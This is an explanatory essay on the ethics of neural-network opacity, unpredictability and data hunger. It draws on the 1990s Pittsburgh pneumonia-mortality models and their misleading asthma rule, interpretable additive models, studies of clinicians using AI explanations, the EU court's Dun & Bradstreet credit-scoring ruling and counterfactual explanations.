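# Opacity, unpredictability and data hunger: ethical problems of neural-network machine learning

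## How neural networks learn, and three complaints about them

A neural network is a computer program that computes answers by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each link between two units has an adjustable number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Programmers do not choose the weights themselves but use a procedure called training, which runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors on those examples. Neural networks now read medical scans, recognise faces, steer cars and produce the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

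Critics make three complaints about programs built this way. No one can fully explain why a network gave a particular output (opacity). A network can respond to a particular input in a way no one foresaw (unpredictability). It also needs far more examples than a person does to learn a comparable task (data hunger), and many of those examples were made by or about people whom nobody asked for permission. All three problems result from the training procedure, which is simple enough to follow by hand on a very small network.

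### A network with nine weights

Michigan Tech's *CS4811 Neural Network Training Example* (2006), a course handout, works through a network with two inputs, one output unit and two "hidden" units in between. The network must learn to output 1 when the two inputs are the same and 0 when they differ. Its weights start at random values. The first training example is the pair 1 and 0, so the correct output is 0.

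Each hidden unit multiplies every input by the weight on its link, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The first hidden unit has weights 2 and −2 and a bias of 0, so its sum is 1 × 2 + 0 × (−2) + 0 = 2, which the sigmoid converts to 0.881. The second hidden unit outputs 0.5. The output unit takes these two numbers as inputs. Its weights are 3 and −2 and its bias is −1, so its sum is 3 × 0.881 − 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.642, which the sigmoid converts to 0.655. The correct output is 0, so the error is 0.655.

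The link from the first hidden unit to the output has a weight of 3. The answer was too high and this link pushed it up, so the weight has to come down. The size of the reduction is based on the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes, which can be found with calculus. The error signal at the output is (0 − 0.655) × 0.655 × (1 − 0.655) = −0.148. Multiplying this by 0.881, the value the hidden unit sent along the link, gives an adjustment of −0.130, so the weight falls from 3 to 2.870. This change alone lowers the output from 0.655 to 0.629. The procedure is called backpropagation because it also sends the error signal back to the hidden units, whose weights it adjusts in the same way. After all these adjustments, the output for this pair is 0.559.

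The correction worsens the network's answer for the pair 1 and 1. The right answer is 1, but the output falls from 0.197 to 0.146. (The handout stops at the new weights, but these outputs follow from them by the same arithmetic.) Training therefore has to go through the examples many times to find weights that suit all of them tolerably well. Piamsa-nga's *Worked Example* uses a second classroom network of the same shape, in which one weight rises from 0.300 to 0.334 after one example and falls to 0.292 after the next. Its final value will be a compromise among all the examples, and nobody can tell from that value which of them produced it.

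A programmer could have done this job with one line of code that answers 1 if the inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the physics award for neural networks likens such traditional software to a recipe. Anyone who can read the line knows what the program will do for every input and can correct a mistake in it. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, the operator of a conventional program who gets a wrong output looks for the code responsible and fixes it, while the operator of a neural network finds a table of weights that may run to several gigabytes. Large conventional programs are also hard to read, but somebody wrote each line for a purpose, and one can often find out what it was.

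### The held-out test

The makers of a network learn little from reading its weights, so they test it. In a held-out test, they set some examples aside before training and count the network's errors on them afterwards. If it gets 30 of 1,000 held-out pictures wrong, they expect it to get about 3% wrong in use, give or take a percentage point because of chance variation in the sample.

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), inferring future performance from a test score requires test examples that played no part in training and were drawn independently from one fixed distribution, meaning a stable mix of cases. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains that a network exploits whatever correlations its training examples contain, useful or accidental, and that these will hold again only if new cases come from the same distribution.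 The paper criticizes practitioners for often treating this condition as a footnote, though the whole method depends on it. Test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so the test cannot show what happens when the distribution changes. Forecasting from a test score therefore also requires assuming that future inputs will resemble past ones, which is a practical form of the philosophical problem of induction.

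Keeping test data out of training has become harder. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) points out that developers now train large forecasting networks on huge datasets that outsiders can only partly audit and that come from the same public repositories as the tests. A network may therefore score well by recalling the test answers. Private test sets and cut-off dates help, but a test published this year can end up in next year's training data.

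### Where the complaints come from

A neural network is opaque in the sense that its weights are hard to interpret. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that the network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone with the file can inspect each weight and recompute each output. But no single weight in the nine-weight network stands for "the same", and in a network with billions of weights, no one can generally say what a given group of them contributes in terms of the network's subject, such as tumours or debts.

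Whether this opacity matters depends on how people use the output. Duede defends the use of opaque networks in research, and one of his examples comes from knot theory. Researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic property of a knot from its geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They inferred that a connection probably existed, and further analysis of the network showed which three geometric quantities mattered most. They then formulated their own conjecture, and a proof of such a conjecture does not depend on the network's reliability. Duede thinks opacity becomes a problem when people treat the output itself as the finding, or base a high-stakes decision on it, such as a diagnosis. A good score on held-out data then gives only inductive support, and he holds that most disciplines require more.

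Neural networks are unpredictable when they can be checked on only a sample of their possible inputs. The nine-weight network has only four possible inputs, so a student can try them all. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2^784 forms, a number with 237 digits. Any held-out test covers a tiny fraction of these, so it can estimate how often the network will fail, but not on which pictures. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, two networks trained on equally fair samples from the same population can also give different answers to the same input. This can happen without any mistake by their makers, because the training examples do not settle what the answer to that input should be.

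Data hunger has the same origin. A programmer who knows a rule can write it into the program, but a network has to learn it from examples, each of which adjusts the weights slightly. People have to supply those examples and often label them too. A column in Communications of the ACM gives the hypothetical example of a network that detects suspicious polyps in images of the colon. Labeling a million images at six minutes each would take physicians 100,000 hours and cost $5 million at the column's wage of $50 an hour (the column prints $50 million, apparently by mistake). This estimate doesn't count the contribution of the patients who provide the images.

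### Kinds of opacity

Suppose a bank rejects a credit card application and the applicant cannot find out why. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'* distinguished three explanations, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises. The bank may be keeping its system secret. It may have published everything, but the applicant cannot read code. Or even the bank's own engineers, with all the weights in front of them, may be unable to explain the decision, because the network combines too many quantities at once for a person to follow.

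Burrell separated these kinds of opacity because they need different remedies, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A court or regulator can order a bank to open its files, and an applicant who cannot read code can bring in someone who can. Neither step helps when even experts cannot understand the system. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) is hopeful that software that generates explanations could help both untrained readers and experts, but is less hopeful about secrecy, which is sometimes legitimate. In practice, the reader's limits and the system's scale can combine to make a system opaque. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that a person fully competent to understand how a network functions may still be unable to go through it because it has too many connections.

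*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) offers a more suspicious reading of the engineers' bafflement. It argues that whoever makes the decisions also chooses the algorithm, and so chooses how opaque it will be. Explainable models often perform nearly as well, and even an unexplainable one usually leaves room for disclosures that would help hold its owner to account. An organisation that says its system is too complex to explain may therefore have chosen that system because the complexity suits it. This seems right for decisions based on tabular data, such as credit records. It is less convincing for photographs or free text, where it is hard to name an explainable model that performs nearly as well as a neural network.

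*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is *shallow* when the people affected do not know how the system reached its output but the institution could find out. It is *standard*, or "black box", opacity when the expert analysts do not know either, and *deep* when they could not possibly know. Shallow opacity includes Burrell's secrecy, and standard opacity roughly matches her problem of scale. Deep opacity has no counterpart in her list, since it concerns what a body of data might reveal. For example, an institution may remove the names from a set of records and release it in good faith, and someone may then identify the people in it by combining it with other records. Analysts cannot rule this out beforehand, because no one knows what methods or other data will become available. Müller is slightly inconsistent about the boundary between standard and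 deep opacity: he writes that standard opacity extends to what experts can know even after research, and later that an expert may overcome it. The distinction is still useful, because better tools for interpreting networks might reduce standard opacity but would not reduce deep opacity.

### Frozen, retrained and learning in use

Many networks, like the one described so far, do not change after training. Such a *frozen* network keeps the weights it had at release, so the program in use is the same one that passed the held-out test. Its performance can decline only if the world around it changes.

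Other networks are *retrained*. Their makers collect new examples, run the training procedure again and release new weights, perhaps under the same product name. Old test results then apply only to the previous version. The pair 1 and 1 in the classroom example showed that an adjustment can improve one answer and make another worse. The makers can deal with this by retesting each version before release, provided the test covers whatever the new training affected.

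A network that *learns in use* keeps adjusting its weights as new cases come in. There is no natural time to test it, because its weights will keep changing after the test, and two hospitals that bought the same product may end up with different weights. A chatbot that picks up a user's name during a conversation usually isn't learning in this sense, because the name is part of its input text and its weights don't change.

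Change therefore adds a fourth difficulty to the three complaints, because a system's good record is weak evidence of how it will behave once someone has altered it or its surroundings have changed.

### Why this is a matter for ethics

Many useful things are opaque to the people who rely on them, and that alone wrongs no one. Müller traces the worry about opacity to the ordinary practice of justifying decisions. Someone who asks why the bank refused her wants reasons that could show the refusal to be fair, not a list of which weights were large. Without those reasons, she can neither accept the refusal on its merits nor argue that it rested on, say, her nationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* also distinguishes the causes of a decision from the reasons for it, and ties responsibility to the reasons.

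People are not very good at giving their reasons either, so some philosophers see a double standard in demanding reasons from machines. Müller concedes this weakness, but answers that people ask one another for justification only up to a point, and ask for more when the stakes are higher, as in courts and safety engineering. He places the duty to justify a decision on the people who base it on a machine's output, not on the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more radical doubt, that a person may have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision but no right to a human decision or a justification. If so, good test results might be all that anyone owes her, and it would matter a great deal how much those results prove.

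Foresight matters because people can guard only against failures they can anticipate, and because blame usually depends on what a person knew or should have known. Consent also depends on knowledge. Müller argues that nobody can give informed consent to a use of data whose main implications no one can state. When a patient lets a hospital add her scan to a training set, neither she nor the hospital can know what a later network will infer from it.

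## A pneumonia model judged too risky to use

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It was accurate on patients it had not been trained on, but the researchers decided it was too dangerous to use in patient care. Their reasons show how a model can pass a sound accuracy test and still give harmful advice.

The researchers wanted to reduce unnecessary hospital stays. Low-risk patients could take antibiotics at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable, leaving hospital beds for high-risk patients. A model that estimated each patient's risk on arrival might help doctors tell the two groups apart.

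### Eight models with similar accuracy

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals. About 11% of them died in hospital. Each record held 46 facts about the patient, such as age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether they had asthma. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

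One of the eight was a neural network with about 600 weights. Another was logistic regression, a standard statistical method in medicine, which works like a single unit of a neural network whose output is treated as a probability. Because it has only one unit, it is easy to interpret. A factor with a positive weight raises the predicted risk, and a factor with a negative weight lowers it.

The models performed almost equally well. Of the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died. The models' error rates differed by at most one percentage point, whether they picked out 10% of the patients or 60%. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a future study would need about 450,000 patients, on average, to confirm a difference between logistic regression and another model.

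Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original project, returned to it two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The paper compares models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On the 14,199 patients, the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02. On a second data set the gap was much wider, with the network scoring 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

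The wider gap appears to come from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), where the scores are 0.863 and 0.774. That study had only 2,287 patients, and its models predicted "dire outcomes", which included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death. Logistic regression also did oddly badly. It scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients but did worse with 1,601, possibly because of how it selected its variables. A model made of readable rules scored 0.851, not significantly worse than the network. The researchers therefore lost less accuracy by rejecting the network than the figures 0.86 and 0.77 suggest.

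### The asthma rule

The project's rule learner searched the training records for rules of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this outcome". Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give the example of a rule that predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and the blood oxygen level is above 47.5. The program rated each rule by how well it fitted the training records. A second program then chose a set of rules that limited serious mistakes, counting a death among "low risk" patients as up to 80 times worse than a false alarm. The sets in the 1997 comparison contained between 90 and 427 rules, but a person could read any single rule and delete it.

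Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recounts that the program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the project's doctors about it. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients and often send them straight to intensive care. This care worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients.

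Neither the 1995 paper on the rule learner nor the 1997 comparison mentions the asthma rule, so the only source for the story of its discovery is Caruana's later accounts. The pattern is better supported, because the 2015 model found it again in the 14,199 records. The doctors' explanation is plausible, but the models' data could not confirm it because the 46 facts do not include who received intensive care. Doctors may also have admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia as a precaution. Since everyone in the records had been admitted to hospital, the asthmatics among them would then have been less ill to begin with. Under either explanation, their low death rate is not evidence that an asthmatic would be safe at home.

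### How treatment can hide a danger

The following invented figures for 2,000 patients show how good treatment can make a dangerous condition look protective.

| | Intensive care | Ordinary care | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 9 of 180 died (5%) | 6 of 20 died (30%) | 15 of 200 died (7.5%) |
| No asthma | 6 of 200 died (3%) | 192 of 1,600 died (12%) | 198 of 1,800 died (11%) |

Asthma makes death more likely under both treatments. The asthmatics still have a lower death rate in the last column because 90% of them received intensive care, compared with 11% of the patients without asthma.

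A rule learner that has no information about treatment can use only the last column. The version in the 2005 study scores a rule as (cases it gets right + 1) / (cases it covers + 2). The rule "if asthma, predict survival" scores 186/202, or 0.92, and "if no asthma, predict survival" scores 1,603/1,802, or 0.89, so asthma counts as the better sign of survival.

A neural network trained on these records would receive the same information. Training would adjust its weights to bring its output for asthmatics close to 7.5%, because that reduces its errors. Tests on held-out patients from the same hospitals would confirm the prediction, since about 7.5% of the asthmatics among them would also have died. Testing the network on asthmatics alone would not reveal the problem either, because its predictions for them are accurate.

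The prediction becomes dangerous when a hospital acts on it. If the hospital gave all 200 asthmatics ordinary care, and 30% of them died as in the table, there would be 60 deaths instead of 15. The prediction was right only because doctors had given asthmatics more than the ordinary care it now seems to justify.

Recording the treatment would solve part of the problem. A model could then predict each patient's outcome under each treatment, and Cooper and colleagues planned such models for hospital and home treatment. But in the table, the estimate for asthmatics in ordinary care would rest on 20 people. In real records, doctors might also have chosen such patients for ordinary care because they seemed the least ill. Sending patients home at random would give better figures, but the 1997 paper rules this out as unethical. It assumes instead that a hospital patient with a very low chance of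 dying would also have a very low chance of dying at home, which is probably false for asthmatics.

### Why the researchers rejected the network

No one observed the asthma pattern in the network. The rule learner had found it in the same data, so Caruana infers that the network had learned it too. The inference is reasonable, especially since logistic regression had also learned the pattern. The researchers could see that model's negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

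The researchers could probably have repaired the network as well. Caruana and colleagues mention retraining it without asthmatics, or labelling all asthmatics in the training data as deaths. But the researchers worried that other patterns of the same kind might be hidden in the weights. In one hypothetical example, pregnant women with pneumonia also receive especially aggressive care, and a network learns from their survival that pregnancy lowers the risk. Nobody could check the network for every such pattern, so the project went ahead only with models that people could read.

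This reasoning somewhat overstates how far the network's opacity kept the researchers from finding such errors. They could have changed the asthma entry in each patient's record from "no" to "yes" and compared the network's outputs before and after. Doing this for 46 factors takes little computation and would probably have exposed the problem. Patterns that depend on several factors at once are harder to find, because there are 1,035 pairs of factors alone, and someone has to look at each result and recognise it as wrong.

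Rejecting an accurate model can also do harm. On the 686 test patients in the 2005 study, the network recommended home treatment for 394, of whom five had a dire outcome. Doctors had actually treated 280 at home, and five of those had a dire outcome. The network would have admitted 18 of these 280 patients, three of whom had a dire outcome. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the network's advice could save almost $1.5 billion a year in the United States, in 1994 dollars. But 132 of the 394 patients had been in hospital, and the study assumed that they would have done equally well at home, the same kind of assumption that the asthma rule had put in doubt.

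### A model that doctors can correct

Caruana and colleagues tried to get high accuracy from a model that a doctor could inspect and change. Their additive model gives each factor a separate score and adds the scores up:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + scores for selected pairs

The odds are the probability of death divided by the probability of survival, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Logistic regression has the same form, but it restricts the score for each factor to a straight line. The additive model can learn a curve, so the score for age can stay flat until 50 and then climb. The training procedure builds these curves from many small decision trees, then searches for pairs of factors whose combined effect the curves have missed. The pneumonia model has 46 single factors and ten pairs, and each of these 56 terms can be drawn as a graph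 or a heat map.

Suppose the baseline is −2.197, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. An age of 86 adds about 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1, so the total is −0.847 and the risk is 30%. If the patient has asthma and the asthma term is −0.5 (an invented value), the risk falls to 21%. A doctor who distrusts that term can change it without altering the others. Setting it to zero restores the 30%, and setting it to +0.5 raises the risk to 41%.

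This model had an AUC of 0.857 on the 14,199 patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. The 2015 comparison doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana reports that the additive model is as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s.

The graphs revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) adds heart disease and an obstructed airway to the list. The heart rate graph showed no patients with a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the database had entered both normal and unmeasured rates as zero. These zeros accounted for 91% of patients.

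Correcting a term still takes judgment. The records cannot show how much asthma raises the risk at home, so a doctor who redraws the term has to get the number from somewhere else. If researchers instead delete the asthma column before training, related factors such as wheezing can absorb some of the misleading pattern. This is presumably why Caruana advises keeping such variables in the data and editing the finished model, although the 2015 paper listed removing the asthma feature as a possible repair for the network. Even after an edit, some of the pattern may remain in the related terms.

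The asthma term is a mistake for some uses of the model but not for others. An insurer forecasting deaths under the usual care should keep it, because asthmatics do die less often under that care, but a hospital deciding whom to send home should remove it. An accuracy score cannot be used to tell these uses apart, because the model and the test data are the same in both.

### Does medicine need to understand its tools?

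The ethical argument against opacity in this case is that it hides errors that accuracy tests cannot reveal, exposing patients to risks that nobody has had a chance to judge. Critics reply that medicine has never required people to understand how a tool works before they use it. Whether patients are owed an explanation is a separate question.

The philosopher Alex John London makes this reply in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains unclear. London also points out that medical explanations have a poor record. Doctors have adopted treatments based on convincing theories, and careful trials have later shown some to be useless or harmful. He would rather regulators require evidence that a system is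 accurate at a specific task, and restrict it to that task.

London is right that knowing a treatment's mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for good treatment. But the best evidence for a drug comes from trials in which some patients receive it and others do not. The pneumonia network had only been compared with records of what happened under existing care. Meeting the standard for drugs would require testing what happens when doctors use it. Cooper and colleagues suggested such a trial in 1997, with some doctors receiving a model's advice and others not. London's restriction to a specific task would also have prevented the network's use, because predicting deaths among hospital patients is a different task from choosing who can stay at home.

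This narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it. A trial detects a harmful pattern only after some patients have been harmed, and it may miss a pattern that affects few people. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 patients in the invented example had asthma. Moving them all to ordinary care would cause four or five extra deaths and raise the overall death rate by about 0.2 percentage points, but chance alone typically moves a rate of this size by about 0.7 points. A readable model might reveal the problem before the trial began.

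Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend opaque systems on more general grounds in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They hold that people can be justified in trusting a result if it comes from a reliable process, one that gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from technical validation, checks that results hold up when conditions vary, the history of similar systems, and expert knowledge. They also argue that using software to explain an opaque system only moves the problem, since people then need a reason to trust that software. Reliability doesn't settle what a doctor should do with a result, which they leave to the doctor's judgment.

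The pneumonia network would have done well on the first kind of evidence, and testing it on similar patients from similar hospitals would have made it look even better. Expert knowledge exposed the asthma pattern, but the experts needed something to examine. A readable rule gave them that, though changing entries in the network's input might have as well. This theory of trust can therefore accommodate the case only if expert knowledge includes examining both what a model has learned and whether its results look right.

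### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants to avoid the problem by using readable models instead of opaque ones wherever they will do. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she objects to the common practice of training an opaque model and then explaining it with a second program. The explanation must be wrong about the model in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also denies that readable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised factors. A readable model also helps its makers find faults in the data, which can make the next version more accurate. One rule she proposes would bar opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well.

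The pneumonia results support her on accuracy. The readable rules came within 0.012 of the network in the 2005 study, and the additive model beat the opaque methods in the 2015 comparison. For data like these, her rule seems right because following it loses little or no accuracy and makes serious errors easier to find.

The size of some models is a more serious difficulty for her position. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 facts about each of almost 200,000 patients. It was about as accurate as the best opaque method, but it had more than 4,000 terms. Nobody is likely to check that many graphs carefully, so the paper instead shows the terms that contributed most to the predictions for individual patients. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 overview from the AI safety research institute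 MIRI, had already asked whether a logical system that is easier to inspect at 200 rules keeps that advantage at 100,000.

People can also miss errors in a readable model. The researchers of the 1990s had several readable models, but they did not recognise the misleading patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease. They caught the asthma rule because it contradicted something every doctor knew. Doctors could miss a false pattern that agrees with medical opinion, however carefully they read the model, and they might delete a true pattern because it is surprising. Models that work directly on images are again harder to check, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. The pneumonia models instead received findings such as "collapsed lung" that a person had already taken from the X-ray.

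### Explanations at the bedside

The doctor using the system may be able to catch its mistakes. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* argues that people with good judgment and a basic knowledge of what a system does can use it responsibly without fully understanding it. The argument is mainly about soldiers, but the paper extends it to medicine. A competent doctor would hesitate to send home an asthmatic with pneumonia, whatever the network's output. She has less to go on when the mistake involves a pattern she has never heard of. Explanations are supposed to help in such cases.

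Experiments with clinicians give this hope little support. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Some of the advice came from deliberately biased models, one of which favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without advice. Biased advice lowered this by 11.3 percentage points on its own, and by 9.1 points when it came with an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. This difference could be due to chance, even though some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

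In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice among 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. One marked the suspicious area on the X-ray, and the other showed similar images from past cases. When the advice was correct, marking the area led to more accurate diagnoses (about 93%, compared with 85% for past cases). When the advice was wrong, accuracy was about 24% with marked areas and 26% with past cases, so neither kind of explanation protected physicians from the error. Physicians were also quicker to trust advice that came with a marked area, whether or not the advice was correct.

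These results are evidence against relying on a busy doctor to spot a model's errors from an explanation of one output. They are less relevant to how the Pittsburgh researchers found the asthma rule. The researchers were reading general rules instead of a prediction about one patient, had time to ask specialists about a surprising rule, and could still change the model before any hospital used it.

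## A phone contract refused on a credit score

The Pittsburgh researchers examined their pneumonia models to protect future patients, but someone whom a model has already turned down wants to know why, and whether she can do anything about it.

An Austrian woman, whom the court papers call CK, wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that sells credit assessments, had found her not creditworthy. CK asked how D&B had reached its result, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court's judgment of 27 February 2025, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), sets out what an explanation of an automated decision must contain under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

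### What the company disclosed

Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information did not let her understand how D&B had arrived at the score. D&B disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that the company had done enough, so CK sued again.

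The information D&B had sent CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the phone operator had refused her because of D&B's assessment. The Vienna court hearing the new case saw clear signs that D&B's information was untrue.

This court asked an expert what D&B would have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different entries receive the same value. An interval might treat all ages from 30 to 39 alike. To let CK check these answers, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. According to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), D&B objected that its logic, including which information it considered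 and how, was a trade secret.

### What the court required

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". Reasoning from the law's purpose, it said that people can't effectively use their right to contest certain decisions a company makes solely by automated means unless they understand the reasons.

D&B therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets CK understand which of her data it used. The description must be concise and intelligible, which rules out both a complex formula and a detailed account of every step in the calculation. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have altered the result. If the Vienna court confirms that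 the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score D&B sent her, the company must explain the difference too.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled out this blanket exception. A company that claims secrecy must now give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. According to the commentary, consumers still have no right to obtain the protected information directly. But the regulator or court can at least check whether the company's account is true, which CK could not do with a score and two words about weighting.

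The ruling deals well with two of the three kinds of opacity that Burrell distinguished. Judges can overcome secrecy by ordering disclosure, and they can help people who cannot read code by requiring explanations in plain language. The third kind, where even the company's own experts cannot understand the system, is harder to address by court order.

### If the score had come from a neural network

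The judgment doesn't identify the kind of model that produced CK's score, so the case should not be cited as one about neural networks. The expert's list suggests a points table, in which each fact about an applicant adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. If so, D&B could show CK line by line where she lost points.

A neural network has no such lines. The effect of an address on its output may depend on the applicant's age and many other entries, so there would be no single value for "address" to disclose. Even if D&B disclosed every weight, it could still be unable to state the principles it had applied.

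Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the system receives no information about race. But the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when someone submits ten applications from people whom human judges consider equally qualified, the system accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

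If the system is a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of readable questions, an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born or used to live in very poor areas, so race has affected its decisions indirectly through address. If it is a complicated neural network, Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, the applicants' race affects the result. They conclude that systems with such social tasks need to be transparent to inspection as well as predictable.

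The ten applications are evidence that the system disadvantages black applicants, and nobody had to look inside the network to get this evidence. Opacity makes it harder to find the cause, which the bank needs to know before it can repair the system. The bank can resubmit rejected applications with only the former address changed and see how many now succeed. This would probably reveal whether the network uses address as a stand-in for race, but it could fail if the network combines many weak clues to race, none of which would reverse a decision alone.

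### Two true explanations of one refusal

Changing an application to see whether the answer changes is also the idea behind counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that she would have received a loan if her income had been £45,000. This explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about her, without requiring anyone to understand how the model works internally.

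Suppose a lender uses this invented formula, with a pass mark of 13:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 2 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 30 and two missed payments scores 15 − 4 = 11, so the lender refuses her. She would have scored 13 and passed if her income had been 34 (17 − 4) or if she had missed only one payment (15 − 2). The lender can therefore truthfully tell her that her income was too low by 4, or that she had missed one payment too many.

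For a model with many factors, a computer has to search for such changes. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. The search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data, looking for the altered data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is her real data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, and y′ is the score she needs. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises moving far from her real data. The number λ sets the importance of the first term, and the program raises λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

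The search also needs a way to compare a change in income with a change in missed payments. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the typical spread of that factor, then add up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over all factors k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, which is the median of the distances between each person's value and the median value. Suppose it is 8 for income and 1 for missed payments. The extra income then counts as a change of 4/8 = 0.5 and the removed missed payment as a change of 1, so the program reports the income. If the lender's customers had more similar incomes, with a MAD of 2, the income change would count as 4/2 = 2 and the program would report the missed payment instead, even though the applicant's data and the formula for her score would be the same.

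Other measures of distance can give useless advice. If the program squared the two changes and added them, its advice would be to earn £235 more and miss 0.94 fewer payments. Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Their first search assigned students a "race" of 0.3 or −0.4, although the data contained only 0 for white and 1 for black. They fixed this by allowing only 0 and 1, and the distance measure above then kept most factors unchanged.

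In the experiment, one black student with an exam score of 28 would have needed about 33, and to have been white, for the network to predict an average grade. The explanations for white students mentioned only the exam, although the same network had produced their predictions. A counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that race affected the result, but the lack of such a change doesn't show that race had no effect. The bank in the mortgage example could give every rejected black applicant a true explanation about income and never mention addresses. Wachter and colleagues say that large-scale statistical analyses are probably better tools for finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions, and probably the best available.

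They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. In the loan example, the missed-payment explanation does little to help the applicant get a different result next month, because she can't undo a missed payment. But if she knows that she paid on time and the lender recorded it wrongly, it shows that correcting the record would have reversed the refusal. The income explanation gives her a goal, though only while the lender keeps the same formula and pass mark. It also assumes that her other data stay the same, but a better-paid job might, for example, shorten her record with her current employer.

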